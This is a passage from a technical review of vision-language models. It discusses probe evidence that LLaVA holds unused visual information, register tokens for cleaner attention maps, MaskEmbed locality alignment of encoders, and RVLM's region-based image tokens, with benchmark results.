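The lower bound allows for classifiers that find evidence where there is none. The researchers added noise to the object, which should hide the evidence, and measured how often the classifiers then found nothing:

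share of errors with unused information ≥ 1 − (nothing found in the original) / (nothing found with noise)

For LLaVA, the classifiers found nothing in 15.6% of the original errors. A lower bound of 77.5% implies that they found nothing in about 69% with noise, since 1 − 15.6/69.3 = 0.775.

The bound assumes that the noisy pictures accurately represent cases where the evidence is missing. That may not hold if "yellow" ranks highly at a token just because the token encodes a banana. Noise would hide the banana along with its color, so the test would not detect this shortcut. But a model that relies on typical colors should answer correctly when the banana is yellow, so such cases are probably rare among the errors.

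The estimate depends mainly on the attribute classifier. The object classifier learned to distinguish the object's region from the rest of the picture, and in LLaVA it does so almost perfectly, so it will accept nearly every true region. Decoding an attribute also doesn't prove that the model could have used it.

Veikherman and colleagues provide some evidence that it could. They increased the attention from every text token to the object's region in all layers, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where they had found the evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The difference supports their account, though about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained. The comparison covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the change would make wrong. The intervention also requires knowing where the object is.

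An earlier paper, *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025), found an even larger gap between probes and answers when LLaVA-1.5 7B was asked to identify dog breeds and bird species. A linear probe on the encoder's output was correct 92.1% of the time, and one on the projector's output 88.0%, but the model's own answers were correct only 27.3% of the time. For ordinary objects, the three figures were 98.0%, 97.5% and 93.6%.

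For breeds and species, the main problem may be that the model hasn't learned which name goes with which appearance. The probes learned the names from labeled pictures, whereas only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. A larger language model also helps. Going from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, while the encoder probe's accuracy stayed at about 90%.

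Chandhok and colleagues averaged the features over the whole image before training the probes, so their results show that the information is present but not which tokens hold it. The averaging may also explain why the pattern reversed for spatial questions, where the model's answers were better than the probes' answers, because it discards most of the information about where content was in the image.

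### Cleaner attention maps from registers

Removing the high-norm tokens can improve the token map. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues did this in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B by editing 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons. The bright spots disappeared from the language model's attention maps, which made some errors easier to diagnose. When a question concerned the man closest to the camera, the cleaned map showed that the model was attending to the wrong place. But scores on the eight benchmarks the researchers used changed by only −0.5 to +0.8 points. They did not test the model on drawing boxes or pointing, so their results do not show that cleaner maps improve grounding.

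The extra token improved the encoders' own results on some tests but not others. When Jiang, Dravid and colleagues used OpenCLIP's attention map to segment ImageNet pictures, the token raised the mean overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% but lowered the share of correctly labeled pixels from 76.0% to 74.2%. For finding objects without supervision, DINOv2's success rate on Pascal VOC 2007 rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, while OpenCLIP's stayed almost unchanged (30.8% and 30.9%). Trained registers produced much the same pattern.

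### Training the encoder to keep content in place

Covert, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*, retrained encoders so that each patch's vector describes that patch. Their method, MaskEmbed, starts with two copies of a finished encoder. The first copy stays frozen and processes a picture with some patches masked. The second processes the full picture, and the researchers then set its output vectors for the same patches to zero. A small decoder has to reproduce the first copy's output from the vectors that remain:

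loss = | decoder(masked output of the full picture) − output of the masked picture |²

If the mask covers a dog on a lawn, the frozen copy processes a picture without the dog, so the decoder has to reproduce an empty lawn. Any information about the dog that the second copy has put into the lawn tokens makes this harder. Over many random masks, training should therefore favor vectors that keep each patch's content separate. This training took less than 1% of the computation used to train CLIP.

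Covert and colleagues tested the encoders by training a small network on each one's output to predict which COCO objects each patch contained. For the base-size CLIP model, average recall (the share of objects found) rose from 44.6% to 46.3%, and recall for the whole image rose from 52.6% to 54.6%.

They then built vision-language models from the retrained CLIP and SigLIP encoders and Llama-2 7B. With the usual projector, which processes each token separately, the retrained encoder made the model slightly worse. When the researchers used MaskEmbed's decoder as the projector instead, grounding scores improved, including those on all three versions of RefCOCO. Part of the improvement came from this stronger projector, but the RefCOCO gains remained when they compared the model with one that also had a stronger projector but used an unmodified encoder.

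The decoder is a two-layer transformer, so the patches can exchange information again before they reach the language model. The gains therefore don't show that a language model does best with strictly local tokens. Covert and colleagues also tried an encoder whose patches could not exchange information, and it performed poorly. A patch apparently needs some context to be recognizable, since a small area of brown fur could belong to many animals.

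### Tokens that follow regions

*RVLM* (Khosla, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into connected regions of similar color and combines the encoder's vectors for up to 16 patches of a region into one token. A large region yields several tokens, and an object can span several regions. RVLM used an average of 773 image tokens per test example, 21.5% fewer than the 985 used by a model with the same architecture and training that combines patches in fixed blocks.

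| Average score | Patch tokens | Region tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at objects | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| Counting | 90.2 | 91.1 |
| Segmentation | 69.9 | 71.2 |
| Depth | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Questions about images | 85.2 | 84.4 |

Grounding scores improved slightly here. The losses came mainly from small details, which can disappear into the larger region around them. The score on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, fell from 79.2 to 74.3, and the score for pointing at small items on computer screens fell from 29.3 to 26.0.

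RVLM points by selecting a region token, then one of that region's patches, and finally a cell in a 4 by 4 grid within the patch, rather than by writing coordinates as text. It can do this because it keeps the original patch vectors and a record of which region each patch belongs to. When Khosla and colleagues replaced patch tokens with region tokens without adapting the rest of the design, the score on one pointing test dropped from 84.4 to 10.0. With the full design, it was 86.6.

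Grouping by color worked as well as grouping by learned features, provided that the regions covered the whole picture, stayed connected and preserved small text. The regions therefore don't need to correspond to meaningful objects. Some of the learned methods produced disconnected regions. With one, about 37% of the region tokens in text-heavy pictures covered disconnected areas after 1,000 training steps, so a single position couldn't describe each of these tokens.

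Khosla and colleagues also shortened the patch model's input to the same number of tokens by deleting or merging patches. The model became only slightly worse at general questions about images, but much worse at pointing, segmentation and depth. Deleting a token removes the model's record of that part of the image, and merging tokens can blur which part the content came from.
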